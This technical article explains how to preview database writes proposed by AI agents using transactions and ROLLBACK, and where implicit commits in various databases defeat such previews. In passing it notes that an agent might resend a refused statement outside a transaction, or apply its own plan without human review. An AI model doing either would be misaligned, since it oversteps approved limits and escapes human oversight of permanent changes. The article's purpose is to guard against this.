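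A preview without an error shows only that the write obeys the rules declared in the schema, except those the database checks at commit. But many important rules aren't in the schema. Most databases can easily enforce that a price is positive or that an email address is unique within one table. A limit on the number of students per adviser involves several rows, so companies usually leave such rules to the application. An agent that sends its own SQL bypasses the application and its checks.

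In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) of the University of Maryland tested whether language models add the missing checks themselves. They used a schema with people and course content spread over several tables, and chose six rules that the schema didn't declare. One rule limited each instructor to five advisees, another required everyone with the same role to have the same access profile, and the other four required IDs, names or email addresses to be unique across several tables.

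For each of the six rules, they described one specific insert or update and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL, five times each. The prompts in these 60 trials didn't mention the rules. They then ran another 60 trials with all six rules in the prompt. They read and classified the SQL but didn't run it.

Without the rules in the prompt, none of the 60 statements contained a check. Adding the rules led to checks in most statements, but those checks would do different things. The last column below shows the expected preview result if the write would break the rule.

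| SQL with the rules in the prompt | Trials | Expected preview |
|---|---|---|
| Writes only if the rule still holds | 40 | 0 rows, no error |
| Checks the rule and raises an error | 15 | An error |
| Writes without a check | 4 | A normal result |
| Empty response | 1 | Nothing to run |

The first result isn't very surprising, since nobody had asked the models for checks and the prompts supplied nearly all the values. The experiment used only one schema and doesn't show how often agents break such rules in practice. But it does show why an error-free preview is weak evidence that a write follows the rules. An INSERT that gives an instructor a sixth advisee would appear in the preview as one new row, with no error.

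A preview would help with the 40 statements that silently do nothing when the rule fails. Kalumin and Deshpande warn that whoever runs such a statement has to check the row count to notice that nothing changed. A preview returns that count before anyone relies on the write. The tool server should treat zero rows as a warning, because an upper limit on the row count alone would let the write through.

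The 15 statements that raise an error are the easiest to preview, but most can still fail to protect the data when two sessions write at once. Only one of the 60 responses used PostgreSQL's general solution, the Serializable isolation level with retries. The checks also made the SQL harder to review. For the rule on unique person IDs, the SQL's average length rose from 16 words to 153.

Kalumin and Deshpande conclude that the database should enforce these rules itself, and they built a PostgreSQL extension that does so for several kinds of rule that span rows or tables. Until a rule is in the schema, a tool server can check it with a query inside the preview transaction. For the limit on advisees, if each student's row names an adviser, the query could be:

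```sql
SELECT advisor_id, count(*) FROM student
WHERE advisor_id IS NOT NULL
GROUP BY advisor_id HAVING count(*) > 5;
```

If the query returns a row after the write but didn't before it, the write breaks the rule. A company could keep a list of such queries and have the server run them in every preview, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent.

No such query would catch the mistaken UPDATE on expired trials. Paying customers sometimes close their accounts, so a company can't forbid closing a paid account. A reviewer still has to compare the affected rows with the request.

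## Which databases can roll back a schema change?

Some databases treat a schema change as part of the transaction and undo it on ROLLBACK. In others, including MySQL, a schema change commits the transaction, which makes every earlier write in the preview permanent.

Suppose an agent working on a MySQL database has to close the expired trials and add a column for the closing date. The tool server runs both statements in one preview:

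```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed' WHERE trial_ends < DATE '2026-12-01';
ALTER TABLE accounts ADD COLUMN closed_on DATE;
ROLLBACK;
```

As before, the UPDATE matches three open accounts, and two of them belong to paying customers.

| After this line | The three accounts | New column | Open transaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Open | Missing | Yes |
| UPDATE | Closed, but only this session sees it | Missing | Yes |
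| ALTER TABLE | Closed for everyone | Present | No |
| ROLLBACK | Closed for everyone | Present | No |

MySQL commits the open transaction before it runs the ALTER TABLE, which makes the UPDATE permanent. Without the ALTER TABLE, MySQL could have rolled the UPDATE back. MySQL then adds the column and commits that too. The ROLLBACK has nothing left to cancel but still returns "Query OK", so the preview would appear to have succeeded even though two paying customers had lost their accounts.

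This is an implicit commit, which a database performs because of the kind of statement it received.

### MySQL and MariaDB

MySQL's manual lists about 60 statements that cause an implicit commit, 35 of them DDL. The main groups are:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Schema changes | ALTER TABLE, CREATE INDEX, DROP TABLE, TRUNCATE TABLE |
| Accounts and permissions | CREATE USER, GRANT, REVOKE, SET PASSWORD |
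| Maintenance | ANALYZE TABLE, CHECK TABLE, OPTIMIZE TABLE |
| Copying data to other servers | START REPLICA, STOP REPLICA |
| Transactions and locks | BEGIN, LOCK TABLES |

In MySQL, even ANALYZE TABLE, which refreshes the planner's statistics, and CHECK TABLE, which checks a table for damage, commit the open transaction. If a tool server ran either of them between a write and its ROLLBACK, the ROLLBACK would not undo the write. TRUNCATE TABLE empties a table, much like a DELETE without a WHERE clause, but MySQL can roll back only the DELETE.

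A server might save the keys of the rows that a write is about to change in a temporary table, which exists only for one session. CREATE TEMPORARY TABLE doesn't commit the transaction, but ROLLBACK doesn't remove the table, so the next preview on the same connection could fail because the table already exists. Adding an index to the temporary table does commit the transaction, so an attempt to speed up a preview could make the previewed write permanent.

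A schema change can commit earlier writes even if it fails. In *ALTER TABLE does not roll back*, Toom (2007) reported a test on a MySQL 5.0 table containing the values "before" and "after". He opened a transaction, inserted a second "after", and ran an ALTER TABLE to require unique values, which failed because of the duplicate. He then sent ROLLBACK, but the second "after" was still in the table. An agent that received only the error would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

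Toom considered this a serious bug because it can destroy data. In a simpler test, he dropped a column inside a transaction and rolled back, and the column was still gone. MySQL's staff replied that the manual documents the behaviour, and the InnoDB developer Heikki Tuuri reclassified the report as a feature request. The current manual, for version 9.7, has the same rule, and its section *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* advises developers to keep DDL out of transactions.

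MySQL also has a feature called atomic DDL, which ensures that each schema change either takes effect completely or not at all, even if the server crashes halfway through. For example, if `DROP TABLE a, b` fails because table b doesn't exist, table a remains. Atomic DDL is easy to mistake for DDL that a user can roll back, but it covers only one statement at a time. According to MySQL's manual, it is not transactional DDL, because each DDL statement still ends any open transaction. Once a DROP TABLE has succeeded, ROLLBACK can't bring the table back. If Wisp had used MySQL, even previewing the DROP TABLE statements would have destroyed its tables.

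MariaDB, a database that developers split off from MySQL in 2009, follows nearly the same rule. MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* confirms that the commit comes before the statement runs, so it happens even if the statement fails. MariaDB also has a variable that shows whether a transaction is still open:

```sql
SELECT @@in_transaction;
```

A tool server can run this query just before its ROLLBACK. If the result is 0, the transaction has already ended, and the server should report that the write may be permanent. The check doesn't prevent the damage, but a person who learns of it within seconds has a better chance of repairing it.

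### Oracle

Oracle commits before and after a schema change. According to Oracle's manual for version 12.2, the first commit happens before any DDL statement with valid syntax, even if the statement then fails. The second happens only if the statement succeeds. Oracle's newer manual also describes a commit before and after every DDL statement, which runs as its own transaction.

The condition about syntax leads to an odd difference between two typing errors. Suppose an agent has updated some accounts and then tries to drop a table called `old_orders`:

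| Statement | Error | Is the earlier UPDATE permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| `DORP TABLE old_orders` | Invalid syntax | No |
| `DROP TABLE old_ordrs` | No such table | Yes |

Both statements return an error and drop no table, but the second one commits the UPDATE. A tool server therefore can't treat an error from Oracle as proof that the transaction is still open.

Oracle and MySQL also differ in how they handle writes after the schema change. In a test described on MSSQLTips, Gigoyan ran a DELETE, a CREATE TABLE and another DELETE on Oracle, then rolled back. The first deletion was permanent, but Oracle undid the second because a new transaction had started after the CREATE TABLE. In MySQL's default mode, both deletions would be permanent, because the implicit commit ends the transaction that BEGIN opened and MySQL returns to autocommit. A reviewer using a preview on Oracle could therefore see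 that the last write was undone while an earlier one remained.

Oracle's *Types of SQL Statements* also lists some statements as DDL that a developer might not expect, including GRANT, REVOKE, ANALYZE, TRUNCATE and COMMENT. COMMENT only attaches a description to a table or column, but if an agent closes some accounts and then uses COMMENT to describe the status column, that statement commits the closures. Oracle's in-memory database TimesTen has the same commit behaviour, according to *TimesTen DDL Commit Behavior*.

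### Why PostgreSQL can undo a schema change

PostgreSQL describes its tables in other tables, called system catalogues. One catalogue has a row for every table, and another has a row for every column. When someone adds a column, PostgreSQL inserts a row into the second catalogue. That row belongs to the current transaction, like a new row in `accounts`. After a ROLLBACK, PostgreSQL ignores the row, and the column no longer exists.

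PostgreSQL handles DROP TABLE similarly. It marks the table's catalogue rows as deleted but keeps its data files until the transaction commits. If the transaction rolls back, the catalogue rows are valid again and the data is still there.

A database needs more than a transactional catalogue to let users roll back a schema change. MySQL's atomic DDL also relies on such a catalogue, but MySQL commits the user's transaction before changing the schema. PostgreSQL makes the change inside the user's transaction, so the user can roll it back.

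On PostgreSQL, a preview can therefore test a schema change against the real data. Suppose an agent proposes a rule that no two customers may have the same email address:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD CONSTRAINT one_email UNIQUE (email);
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL checks every existing customer. If two share an address, the preview returns an error, which shows that the agent has to deal with the duplicates first. The statement also locks the table until the rollback, so other transactions on a busy system may have to wait.

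A preview can also run several related changes together. For example, it can add a column, fill it from existing data and show the reviewer some of the results. For DROP TABLE, the server can count the rows first. The reviewer would then see that the change destroys two million rows, whereas jpka's server reports zero.

PostgreSQL can also undo part of a migration. *Postgres vs. MySQL*, an article by the database tool company Bytebase, shows this with a savepoint, a marker inside a transaction. The example creates a table, sets a savepoint, adds an email column and then rolls back to the savepoint, which removes the column but keeps the table. A tool server could set a savepoint before each step of a migration. If a step failed, the server could roll back to the savepoint and test any remaining steps that didn't depend on the failed one.

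PostgreSQL does not allow some statements inside a transaction block (the part between BEGIN and COMMIT or ROLLBACK), including those that create or drop databases and tablespaces, the storage locations for a database's files. PostgreSQL 19 added REPACK, a command that reorganizes how a table is stored. Command Prompt, a PostgreSQL support company, reports in *Two features just left PostgreSQL 19* that the developers decided on 8 September 2026, shortly before the release, that REPACK with its ANALYZE option could not run in a transaction block either. The developers described this restriction as temporary.

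Such a refusal is safe because the statement never runs. But the error doesn't show what the statement would do, and an agent may respond by sending the statement again outside a transaction, where its effects would be permanent. The tool server should report that it can't preview the statement and ask a person whether to run it.

### SQL Server and SQLite

SQL Server can roll back most common schema changes. Examples listed by SQLServerCentral, a site for database administrators, include creating and dropping tables, views, procedures and indexes, and most changes to columns. The site also warns that some DDL statements commit automatically or can't be rolled back. A tool server for SQL Server should therefore have a list of the schema changes it can preview, based on Microsoft's manual for the installed version.

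CanMyDB's *Transactional DDL*, a table on a comparison website, lists SQLite as fully supporting DDL rollback. It gives PostgreSQL the same rating even though PostgreSQL can't run some statements inside a transaction, so a "full" rating may still have exceptions. But developers can easily test a statement in SQLite by running it on a copy of the database file.

### Databases that are compatible with PostgreSQL

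Several distributed databases, which spread their data over many machines, accept PostgreSQL's SQL and work with its client libraries, so a tool server written for PostgreSQL may connect to them without changes. But compatible SQL doesn't guarantee that ROLLBACK will undo a schema change.

**CockroachDB** behaves much like MySQL by default. When its `autocommit_before_ddl` setting is on, any schema change inside a transaction first commits the transaction. Cockroach Labs' *SET {session variable}* lists the default as "on", as the company's documentation for version 25.2 already did. The main page on schema changes explains how to enable the setting but doesn't mention that it is on by default, so a developer who reads only that page could easily assume it is off.

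Running the example with the UPDATE and the ALTER TABLE on CockroachDB would close the three accounts, commit, and add the column. The final ROLLBACK would produce only a warning. With the setting off, a ROLLBACK outside a transaction produces an error, which a tool server is more likely to detect.

However, turning the setting off doesn't make CockroachDB behave like PostgreSQL. Cockroach Labs' *Online Schema Changes*, in the version 26.3 manual, explains that a fully transactional schema change would have to reach every machine before other transactions could continue. This would stop the application, so CockroachDB runs most schema changes as background jobs. CREATE TABLE and CREATE INDEX are exceptions and can run in a transaction like any other statement.

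The manual includes an example that shows why this matters for previews. A table contains the values 1, 2 and 3. A transaction adds a rule that all values must be unique, inserts another 3, and commits. CockroachDB then returns this error:

```text
transaction committed but schema change aborted
```

The table contains the second 3 but lacks the rule. A preview that ended with ROLLBACK would not have shown this error, because the schema change fails only at commit. Both statements would have appeared to work.

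Cockroach Labs also warns that when CockroachDB rolls back a dropped column, the column can come back with some or all of its data missing. In some cases, the rollback fails and prevents any further schema changes to the table. A tool server should therefore never preview a column drop on CockroachDB.

The safer place to turn the setting off is the connection string, the text that specifies how a program connects. A server can also use a SET command, but client software sometimes drops a connection and opens a new one without notifying the program. The new connection would have the default setting, and the next preview of a schema change would commit.

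**YugabyteDB** can roll back schema changes only if an administrator has set `ysql_yb_ddl_transaction_block_enabled` to true on the database servers. Yugabyte's *Transactional DDL* describes this as an early-access feature that is off by default. In Yugabyte's example, a transaction inserts a row, adds a column and inserts another row that uses the new column. ROLLBACK then removes both rows and the column, as it would in PostgreSQL.

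The promotional material is less precise about this. *Transactional DDL in YugabyteDB*, from YugabyteDB Tips, describes the PostgreSQL behaviour as "fully realized" in version 2025.1. A developer who relied on that description and kept the default setting could run previews without the protection those previews need.

Yugabyte's manual lists two restrictions that apply even with the feature on. Concurrent schema changes in the same database can conflict, so the tool server must be able to retry. A transaction also can't combine savepoints with DDL, which rules out testing a migration step by step. Version 2026.1, released on 29 June, adds savepoint support for DDL, but only as a preview feature for trials outside production (Yugabyte, 2026).

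**Aurora DSQL**, a distributed database from Amazon Web Services (AWS), doesn't allow the transaction in the MySQL example. According to AWS's *DDL and distributed transactions in Aurora DSQL*, a transaction can contain only one DDL statement and can't combine it with DML. A schema change therefore can't commit an earlier UPDATE.

AWS doesn't explain what ROLLBACK does to a single DDL statement in DSQL. A simple CREATE TABLE would presumably disappear, since AWS describes schema changes as distributed transactions. But some operations run in the background. AWS's *DSQL SQL Dialect* says that creating an index requires the ASYNC form, and that the user has to check later whether the job has finished. A preview that ended before the job did would not show whether the index could be built.

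Aurora DSQL changes quickly, so its restrictions need regular checking. *DSQL SQL Dialect* still lists foreign keys as unsupported, but AWS announced support for them in its *Release notes for Aurora DSQL* on 26 August 2026. The notes, which run to 15 September, list no change to the limit on DDL. A migration tool that AWS released on 25 August still applies one DDL statement per transaction.

Aurora DSQL also limits ordinary writes to 3,000 modified rows per transaction, according to AWS's *Unsupported PostgreSQL features in Aurora DSQL*. A DELETE of 5,000 rows would fail both in a preview and when run for real, so the preview would correctly predict the failure.

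### Testing a database before relying on it

A short test on a disposable table can reveal most of these differences. It should use the same kind of connection as the real previews, because the result can depend on the connection's settings.

```sql
CREATE TABLE preview_test (id int, note varchar(10));
INSERT INTO preview_test VALUES (1, 'before');
BEGIN;
UPDATE preview_test SET note = 'after';
ALTER TABLE preview_test ADD COLUMN extra int;
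ROLLBACK;
SELECT * FROM preview_test;
```

On PostgreSQL, the last line returns one row with two columns, and the note is "before". If the note is "after", the ALTER TABLE has committed the UPDATE. If there is a third column, ROLLBACK didn't undo the schema change. On Aurora DSQL, the ALTER TABLE should fail because the transaction already contains an UPDATE.

A tool server could run this test each time it starts and disable schema previews if the test fails, but the test can't cover every statement. CockroachDB with `autocommit_before_ddl` turned off might pass, yet a schema change it accepts in a preview could still fail later at commit.

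### Refusing schema changes before they reach the database

If a database commits on DDL, the tool server has to block DDL statements before they reach the database. Denying the server's database role permission to alter tables protects the schema, but it isn't enough, because the refused statement may still commit earlier writes. MariaDB and Oracle both commit before a schema change even if the change then fails, and a missing permission is one reason it can fail.

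The safest filter accepts a few known statements and rejects everything else. On MySQL, a server that accepts only INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE doesn't need to recognize the 60 or so statements that cause a commit, or any that a later version adds. The server should identify statements with a SQL parser, because a search for the word ALTER would reject an UPDATE that sets a note to "alter the invoice" and would miss GRANT. A tool like jpka's `delete_rows`, which writes the DELETE itself, gives the agent even less opportunity to send DDL.

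The database can provide a second barrier. In 2016 another user, Pierre-Olivier Vares, suggested in a comment on Toom's report that MySQL should refuse ALTER TABLE inside a transaction, so that developers would notice the mistake. MySQL doesn't do this for ordinary transactions, but it does for XA transactions, which programs use to coordinate a change across several databases. Both MySQL and MariaDB reject statements that would cause an implicit commit while an XA transaction is active. A preview could use one like this:

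```sql
XA START 'preview';
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed' WHERE trial_ends < DATE '2026-12-01';
XA END 'preview';
XA ROLLBACK 'preview';
```

If the agent sent an ALTER TABLE after the UPDATE in an XA transaction, the database would return an error and leave the transaction open. Neither the MySQL nor the MariaDB manual suggests using XA transactions for previews, so a developer should test this behavior on the installed version before relying on it. MariaDB makes an exception for SHUTDOWN, but the tool server's role should not have permission to run that statement.

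A team that can't preview a schema change can still review it by running it on a copy of the database. YugabyteDB 2026.1, for example, can create a clone in seconds, whatever the size of the database, because the clone initially shares its storage with the original. On PostgreSQL, a person can approve a schema change after seeing its preview, but on MySQL or Oracle, the person has to approve it before it first runs on the live database, because that run is permanent.

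The table below gives the result for each database. *CockroachDB 26.4* (Jana and Saraf, 2026) announced a newer version of CockroachDB on 3 November, so anyone using that version should check the settings again.

| Product | Version or date | Result of ROLLBACK after DDL | What a tool should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 19 | Undoes the DDL and earlier writes | Preview DDL, and send refused statements to a person |
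| SQL Server | Check the installed version | Undoes most common DDL | Preview only DDL that Microsoft's manual allows |
| SQLite | Check the installed version | Undoes DDL | Test on a copy of the file first |
| MySQL | 9.7 | Undoes neither the DDL nor earlier writes | Refuse DDL before sending it |
| MariaDB | November 2026 | Undoes neither | Refuse DDL, and check `in_transaction` |
| Oracle | 12.2 and newer manual | Undoes neither | Refuse DDL, including COMMENT and GRANT |
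| CockroachDB, default setting | 26.3 | Undoes neither | Refuse DDL |
| CockroachDB, `autocommit_before_ddl` off | 26.3 | Reliable only for CREATE TABLE and CREATE INDEX | Preview only these two |
| YugabyteDB, default setting | 2026.1 | May leave the DDL in place | Refuse DDL |
| YugabyteDB, transactional DDL on | 2026.1 | Undoes both | Preview DDL, and retry after conflicts |
| Aurora DSQL | September 2026 | Not documented for a single DDL statement | Refuse DDL, and rehearse it on a separate cluster |

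## Do cloud data warehouses and NoSQL stores support such previews?

Most large cloud data warehouses can run a rolled-back preview, and so can the document database MongoDB. Amazon's DynamoDB and the in-memory store Redis can't, because they don't let a client inspect a write before it becomes permanent.

A data warehouse is a database for analysing large amounts of data, such as ten years of sales. NoSQL is a loose term for databases that don't store data as related tables. MongoDB, for example, stores documents, which are records that can each have different fields.

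A preview needs a system that lets a client open a transaction, read its own uncommitted changes and then roll them back. The developer also has to know which statements can't run inside a transaction and how long or large a transaction may be. Vendors update most cloud services automatically, so a tool server should test ROLLBACK regularly, not only at installation.

### Opening and abandoning a transaction in a warehouse

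Snowflake's commands work much like PostgreSQL's. According to Snowflake's *Transactions*, a statement sees the uncommitted changes of earlier statements in its own transaction. But Snowflake offers only the Read Committed isolation level for tables, so the difference between row counts taken before and after a write can include other users' changes.

Snowflake also keeps a transaction open after an error. Suppose an agent previews a change in three steps and the second step fails. PostgreSQL would reject the third step, but Snowflake would run it if the server sent it. The reviewer might then see a half-finished result that looks complete. The `TRANSACTION_ABORT_ON_ERROR` setting makes an error abort the whole transaction, which is safer for previews.

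In BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, a transaction normally has to fit into one query. According to Google Cloud's *Multi-statement transactions*, BigQuery rolls back automatically if the query ends without a commit. This suits a tool server that runs the whole preview in one call, because a forgotten ROLLBACK does no harm. Later statements in the transaction can read changes made by earlier ones, as Google Cloud said when it introduced the feature.

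A BigQuery client can also open a session, in which a transaction can span several queries. If a statement in the transaction fails and no error handler catches the error, the transaction stays active until someone rolls it back or the session ends. An abandoned session can last for 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to sessions*, so a single query is better for a preview.

Databricks released transactions across several tables as a preview on 9 March 2026 (Databricks, 2026). Databricks' *July 2026* (2026) announced general availability on 22 July for managed tables in Delta, the company's usual table format. Transactions that write to tables in another format, Iceberg, were still in private preview.

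Databricks' *Transaction modes* describes two ways to write a transaction, and only one of them suits a preview:

| Form | If every statement succeeds | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `BEGIN ATOMIC ... END` | Databricks commits automatically | SQL warehouses and other recent compute |
| `BEGIN TRANSACTION` | The client chooses COMMIT or ROLLBACK | SQL warehouses only |

If an agent tested a proposed write inside `BEGIN ATOMIC`, the write would become permanent. With `BEGIN TRANSACTION`, the server can run the write, query the result and roll back. Databricks also recommends sending a `ROLLBACK` at the start of each session to clear any transaction that an earlier task left open.

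Microsoft's Fabric Data Warehouse uses the same transaction commands as SQL Server. Microsoft documents that every transaction works from a snapshot of the data at its start, so counts from before and after a write are comparable without any special setting. However, if a preview inserts rows into an empty table and queries them before the rollback, Fabric's automatic statistics may still reflect the discarded rows. Microsoft advises updating the statistics after rolling back a large insert of this kind.

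Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, is based on PostgreSQL. Its ROLLBACK command discards all updates made by the current transaction, according to AWS's *ROLLBACK*, but one common statement prevents this.

### Statements that commit or fail inside the preview

That statement is TRUNCATE. PostgreSQL can roll it back, so a developer might expect the same of Redshift. AWS's *TRUNCATE* shows what happens instead:

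```sql
begin;
truncate date;
rollback;
select count(*) from date;
```

The last line returns 0. TRUNCATE commits the transaction, including any earlier work in it. If an agent changed some prices and then truncated a temporary working table, the price changes would become permanent too.

The warehouses differ widely in how they treat TRUNCATE and changes to permanent tables:

| Warehouse | Schema change in a transaction | TRUNCATE in a transaction |
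|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Commits the open transaction first | Counts as DML, so ROLLBACK should undo it |
| BigQuery | Not supported | ROLLBACK undoes it |
| Redshift | Check AWS's manual for the statement | Commits the transaction |
| Databricks | Not supported | Not on the list of supported statements |
| Fabric | ROLLBACK undoes the supported changes | ROLLBACK undoes it |

Snowflake's rule resembles the implicit commits in MySQL and Oracle. It also covers `CREATE TABLE ... AS SELECT`, which copies query results into a new table. A tool server that used this statement to save the affected rows after an UPDATE would commit the UPDATE. The server should fetch the rows into its own memory instead.

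When autocommit is already off in Snowflake, running `ALTER SESSION SET AUTOCOMMIT = FALSE` also commits the open transaction, even though the setting doesn't change. A server that ran this statement as a precaution just before ROLLBACK would make the previewed write permanent.

BigQuery and Databricks are safer in this respect because they don't accept schema changes to permanent tables in a transaction. BigQuery does let a transaction create and drop temporary tables, so a preview can keep intermediate results in them.

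Fabric accepts the most schema changes. ALTER TABLE used to fail inside a Fabric transaction, according to a post on Microsoft's community site, but a transaction can now add and drop columns. It can also add a uniqueness constraint, but only one marked NOT ENFORCED, which Fabric doesn't check against the data. The preview that found duplicate email addresses in PostgreSQL would therefore run without error in Fabric even if hundreds of customers shared an address.

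### How long a preview can stay open

A preview that finishes within one tool call will rarely reach a time limit. The limits matter if a developer wants to keep the transaction open while a person reviews the result.

| Warehouse | Automatic rollback | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | After 5 idle minutes if it blocks another transaction, otherwise after 4 hours | Check the manual |
| BigQuery | At the end of the query, or of the session if there is one | Changes to 100 tables and 100,000 partition modifications |
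| Databricks, `BEGIN TRANSACTION` | After 10 idle minutes or 48 hours in total | 100 tables |

In Databricks, a transaction left waiting for a reviewer's approval would no longer exist after 15 minutes. Running the write again after approval, as jpka's server does, avoids this problem.

If the tool server crashes, an unfinished Snowflake transaction can survive the lost connection and keep its locks until someone aborts it or the automatic limit applies. A preview can also get stuck waiting for another transaction's lock, for up to 12 hours by default. The tool server should reduce this limit to a few seconds with the `LOCK_TIMEOUT` setting.

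BigQuery queues an ordinary UPDATE that conflicts with another write to the same table and runs it later, but inside a transaction it cancels the conflicting work. A preview can therefore fail even though the same UPDATE would have succeeded outside a transaction. Google Cloud recommends waiting at least 60 seconds before the first retry, so the agent should not treat the error as a fault in its SQL.

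### Paying for the statement twice

Many warehouses charge for the work each query does, so customers pay for a write even if they roll it back. BigQuery's on-demand pricing is based on the amount of data a query processes, while Snowflake charges for the time its compute clusters run.

Suppose an UPDATE reads 2 TB. The preview and the approved write together read 4 TB, and any query that checks the result adds to this. If the agent needs five previews to get the condition right, the total is 12 TB. The extra cost hardly matters on a small table, but an agent that previews writes to a company's largest tables all day could run up a considerable bill.

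Materialized views, which store query results for reuse, save no money or time inside a BigQuery transaction. BI Engine, which speeds up queries by keeping data in memory, doesn't work there either.

BigQuery has a separate dry-run feature that checks a query without running it and estimates how much data it would process. A tool server can use this estimate to stop an expensive preview before it starts, but a dry run can't show which rows a write would change.

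### A bulk price change in MongoDB

Suppose a shop keeps its products in MongoDB and asks an agent to raise the price of all 240 lamps by 10%. The agent proposes an update with `$mul`, an operator that multiplies a field by a number. In JavaScript, the core of the preview is:

```javascript
const lamps = { category: "lamp" };
session.startTransaction();
const before = await products.find(lamps, { session }).toArray();
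await products.updateMany(lamps, { $mul: { price: 1.1 } }, { session });
const after = await products.find(lamps, { session }).toArray();
await session.abortTransaction();
```

The last line is MongoDB's version of ROLLBACK. MongoDB's manual confirms that an aborted transaction discards all its data changes and that nobody outside it ever sees them. Comparing the two lists gives the reviewer a table such as this one, shortened to three lamps:

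| Lamp | Price before | Price in the preview |
|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 40 | 44 |
| Floor lamp | 120 | 132 |
| Made-to-order chandelier | None | 0 |

The shop quotes each chandelier individually, so the chandelier's document has no price field. `$mul` creates a missing field with the value 0. Without the preview, the shop would have listed the chandelier as free. The agent can now restrict the update to lamps that already have a price.

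Every operation in the transaction has to include the session. If the developer forgot `{ session }` in the `updateMany` line, MongoDB would run the update outside the transaction and change the prices permanently. The abort would still succeed but wouldn't undo the update, as when a ROLLBACK reaches the wrong connection in PostgreSQL.

*Production Considerations*, in MongoDB's 7.0 manual, lists several limits on transactions. They work only on a replica set (a group of servers that hold the same data) or a larger cluster, not on a standalone server. By default, a transaction must finish in less than a minute and waits only 5 milliseconds for a lock. Its total size has no fixed limit, but MongoDB aborts it if its changes don't fit in the storage engine's memory cache.

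Some operations, including the `explain` command, can't run in a MongoDB transaction. A transaction can create an index only on a new, empty collection (MongoDB's equivalent of a table), so an agent can't use one to test whether existing products would satisfy a uniqueness rule. If an agent misspells "products" when it inserts a document, MongoDB may create a collection with the misspelled name, and the preview will show a successful insert.

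### Why DynamoDB, Cassandra and Redis can't show the result first

DynamoDB's TransactWriteItems operation groups writes into a single request. Each request can include up to 100 write actions and 4 MB of data, according to AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Transactions*. Either all the writes succeed or none do, and the changes are already permanent when the client receives a successful reply.

Poccia, who announced the feature on AWS's blog, explained that DynamoDB internally performs two writes for each item, one to prepare the transaction and one to commit it. But the client can't stop between them to inspect the result. Customers must also plan and pay for both writes, so changing 240 lamps this way takes 480 writes.

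Apache Cassandra, a distributed database, has a BATCH statement that submits a group of writes together, but the client can't read the new values and then withdraw the batch.

Redis has commands that look like a transaction with a rollback. MULTI starts a group of commands, EXEC runs them and DISCARD abandons them. The manual for Valkey, an open-source offshoot of Redis with the same commands, gives this example, in which each reply appears after the arrow:

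```text
SET foo 1    -> OK
MULTI        -> OK
INCR foo     -> QUEUED
DISCARD      -> OK
GET foo      -> "1"
```

Redis never ran INCR, which adds 1 to a number. It queues every command after MULTI until it receives EXEC, which is why the reply is "QUEUED" and not 2. Because the value is still 1 at the end, a developer could easily and mistakenly conclude that DISCARD had undone the addition. The attempt can reveal invalid syntax, but not how a command would change the data.

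Redis can't roll back a transaction after EXEC. If one command in the group fails, Redis still runs the later ones and doesn't undo the earlier ones, according to Tencent Cloud's manual for its hosted service. The stated reason for leaving out rollbacks is that they would make Redis more complex and slower. That is a reasonable choice for a fast in-memory store, but it rules out previewing writes by rolling them back.

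### Computing the change without writing it

Where a preview isn't possible, the tool server can calculate the change itself. If the shop kept its lamps in DynamoDB, the procedure would be:

1. The server reads all the lamps.
2. It calculates each new price in its own code and writes nothing to the database.
3. It stores a plan with each lamp's key, old price and new price, and issues a plan token.
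4. A person reviews the plan.
5. After approval, the server writes the stored prices.

OMGDB's *Agent-Safe Mutations* describes a document database that can compute a plan for an update before applying it. Its planning tool finds the matching documents, applies the update to copies of them and saves the old and new versions of each in a text file. The agent receives a token, the number of matches and up to three examples. A second tool writes the planned versions in one transaction, and a third can restore the old ones. *Agent-Safe Mutations* suggests showing the plan to a person first, but an agent with write access has all three tools and could apply its own plan.

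A computed plan takes no write locks and can't commit by accident, and the server later writes exactly the values that the reviewer saw. The plan also gives the shop a record for undoing the change.

The main weakness is that the plan shows what the tool's code would do, which may differ from what the database would do. For example, a programmer might sensibly skip lamps without a price, so the plan would leave the chandelier alone. If the server then ran the agent's original `$mul` update on a standalone MongoDB deployment, MongoDB would set the chandelier's price to 0. After approval, the server should therefore write the stored values and never run the original statement. OMGDB reduces this risk by using the same update operators for planning as for other writes.

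Making the plan writes nothing to the database, so the plan also omits whatever the database would do in response to a write. If a trigger rounds each new price to the nearest 50 cents, the plan shows the unrounded price. If a validation rule forbids prices above 1,000, the plan can contain a lamp at 1,045 without warning. The reviewer may also approve all 240 changes before anyone discovers that the server's role has no permission to write. The developer can copy known rules into the planning code, but then somebody has to keep the two versions in sync.

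Applying a large plan can fail halfway. DynamoDB limits a transaction to 100 actions, so updating the 240 lamps takes at least three requests, each of which succeeds or fails separately. If the second request fails, 100 lamps have the new price and the rest may still have the old one. The server needs to record which requests have succeeded so that it can finish the update or restore the old prices.

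Writing back whole documents can also overwrite changes made during the review. OMGDB replaces each document with its planned version, and its manual mentions no check for changes since planning. If a customer bought a desk lamp during the review, reducing the stock from five to four, applying the price change would set the stock back to five. A plan that changes only the price field would leave the stock at four.

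## What stays changed in the database after the rollback?

A rollback restores the rows that a preview changed, but it doesn't reset everything else in the database. Every previewed insert into an automatically numbered table leaves a gap in the ids, which is usually harmless. ROLLBACK has no effect on a few kinds of table, so a previewed write to one of them is permanent.

### Why a rolled-back insert uses up ids

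PostgreSQL usually numbers new rows with a sequence, a counter that it stores separately from the table. Suppose a new `customers` table holds ids 1 and 2, and an agent proposes adding two test customers:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO customers (email, active)
VALUES ('a@example.com', true), ('b@example.com', false)
RETURNING id, email;
ROLLBACK;
```

The preview returns the ids 3 and 4. If the server runs the same INSERT again after approval, the new customers get 5 and 6.

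| Moment | Ids in the table | Last number used |
|---|---|---|
| Before the preview | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Inside the preview | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| After ROLLBACK | 1, 2 | 4 |
| After the approved write | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 6 |

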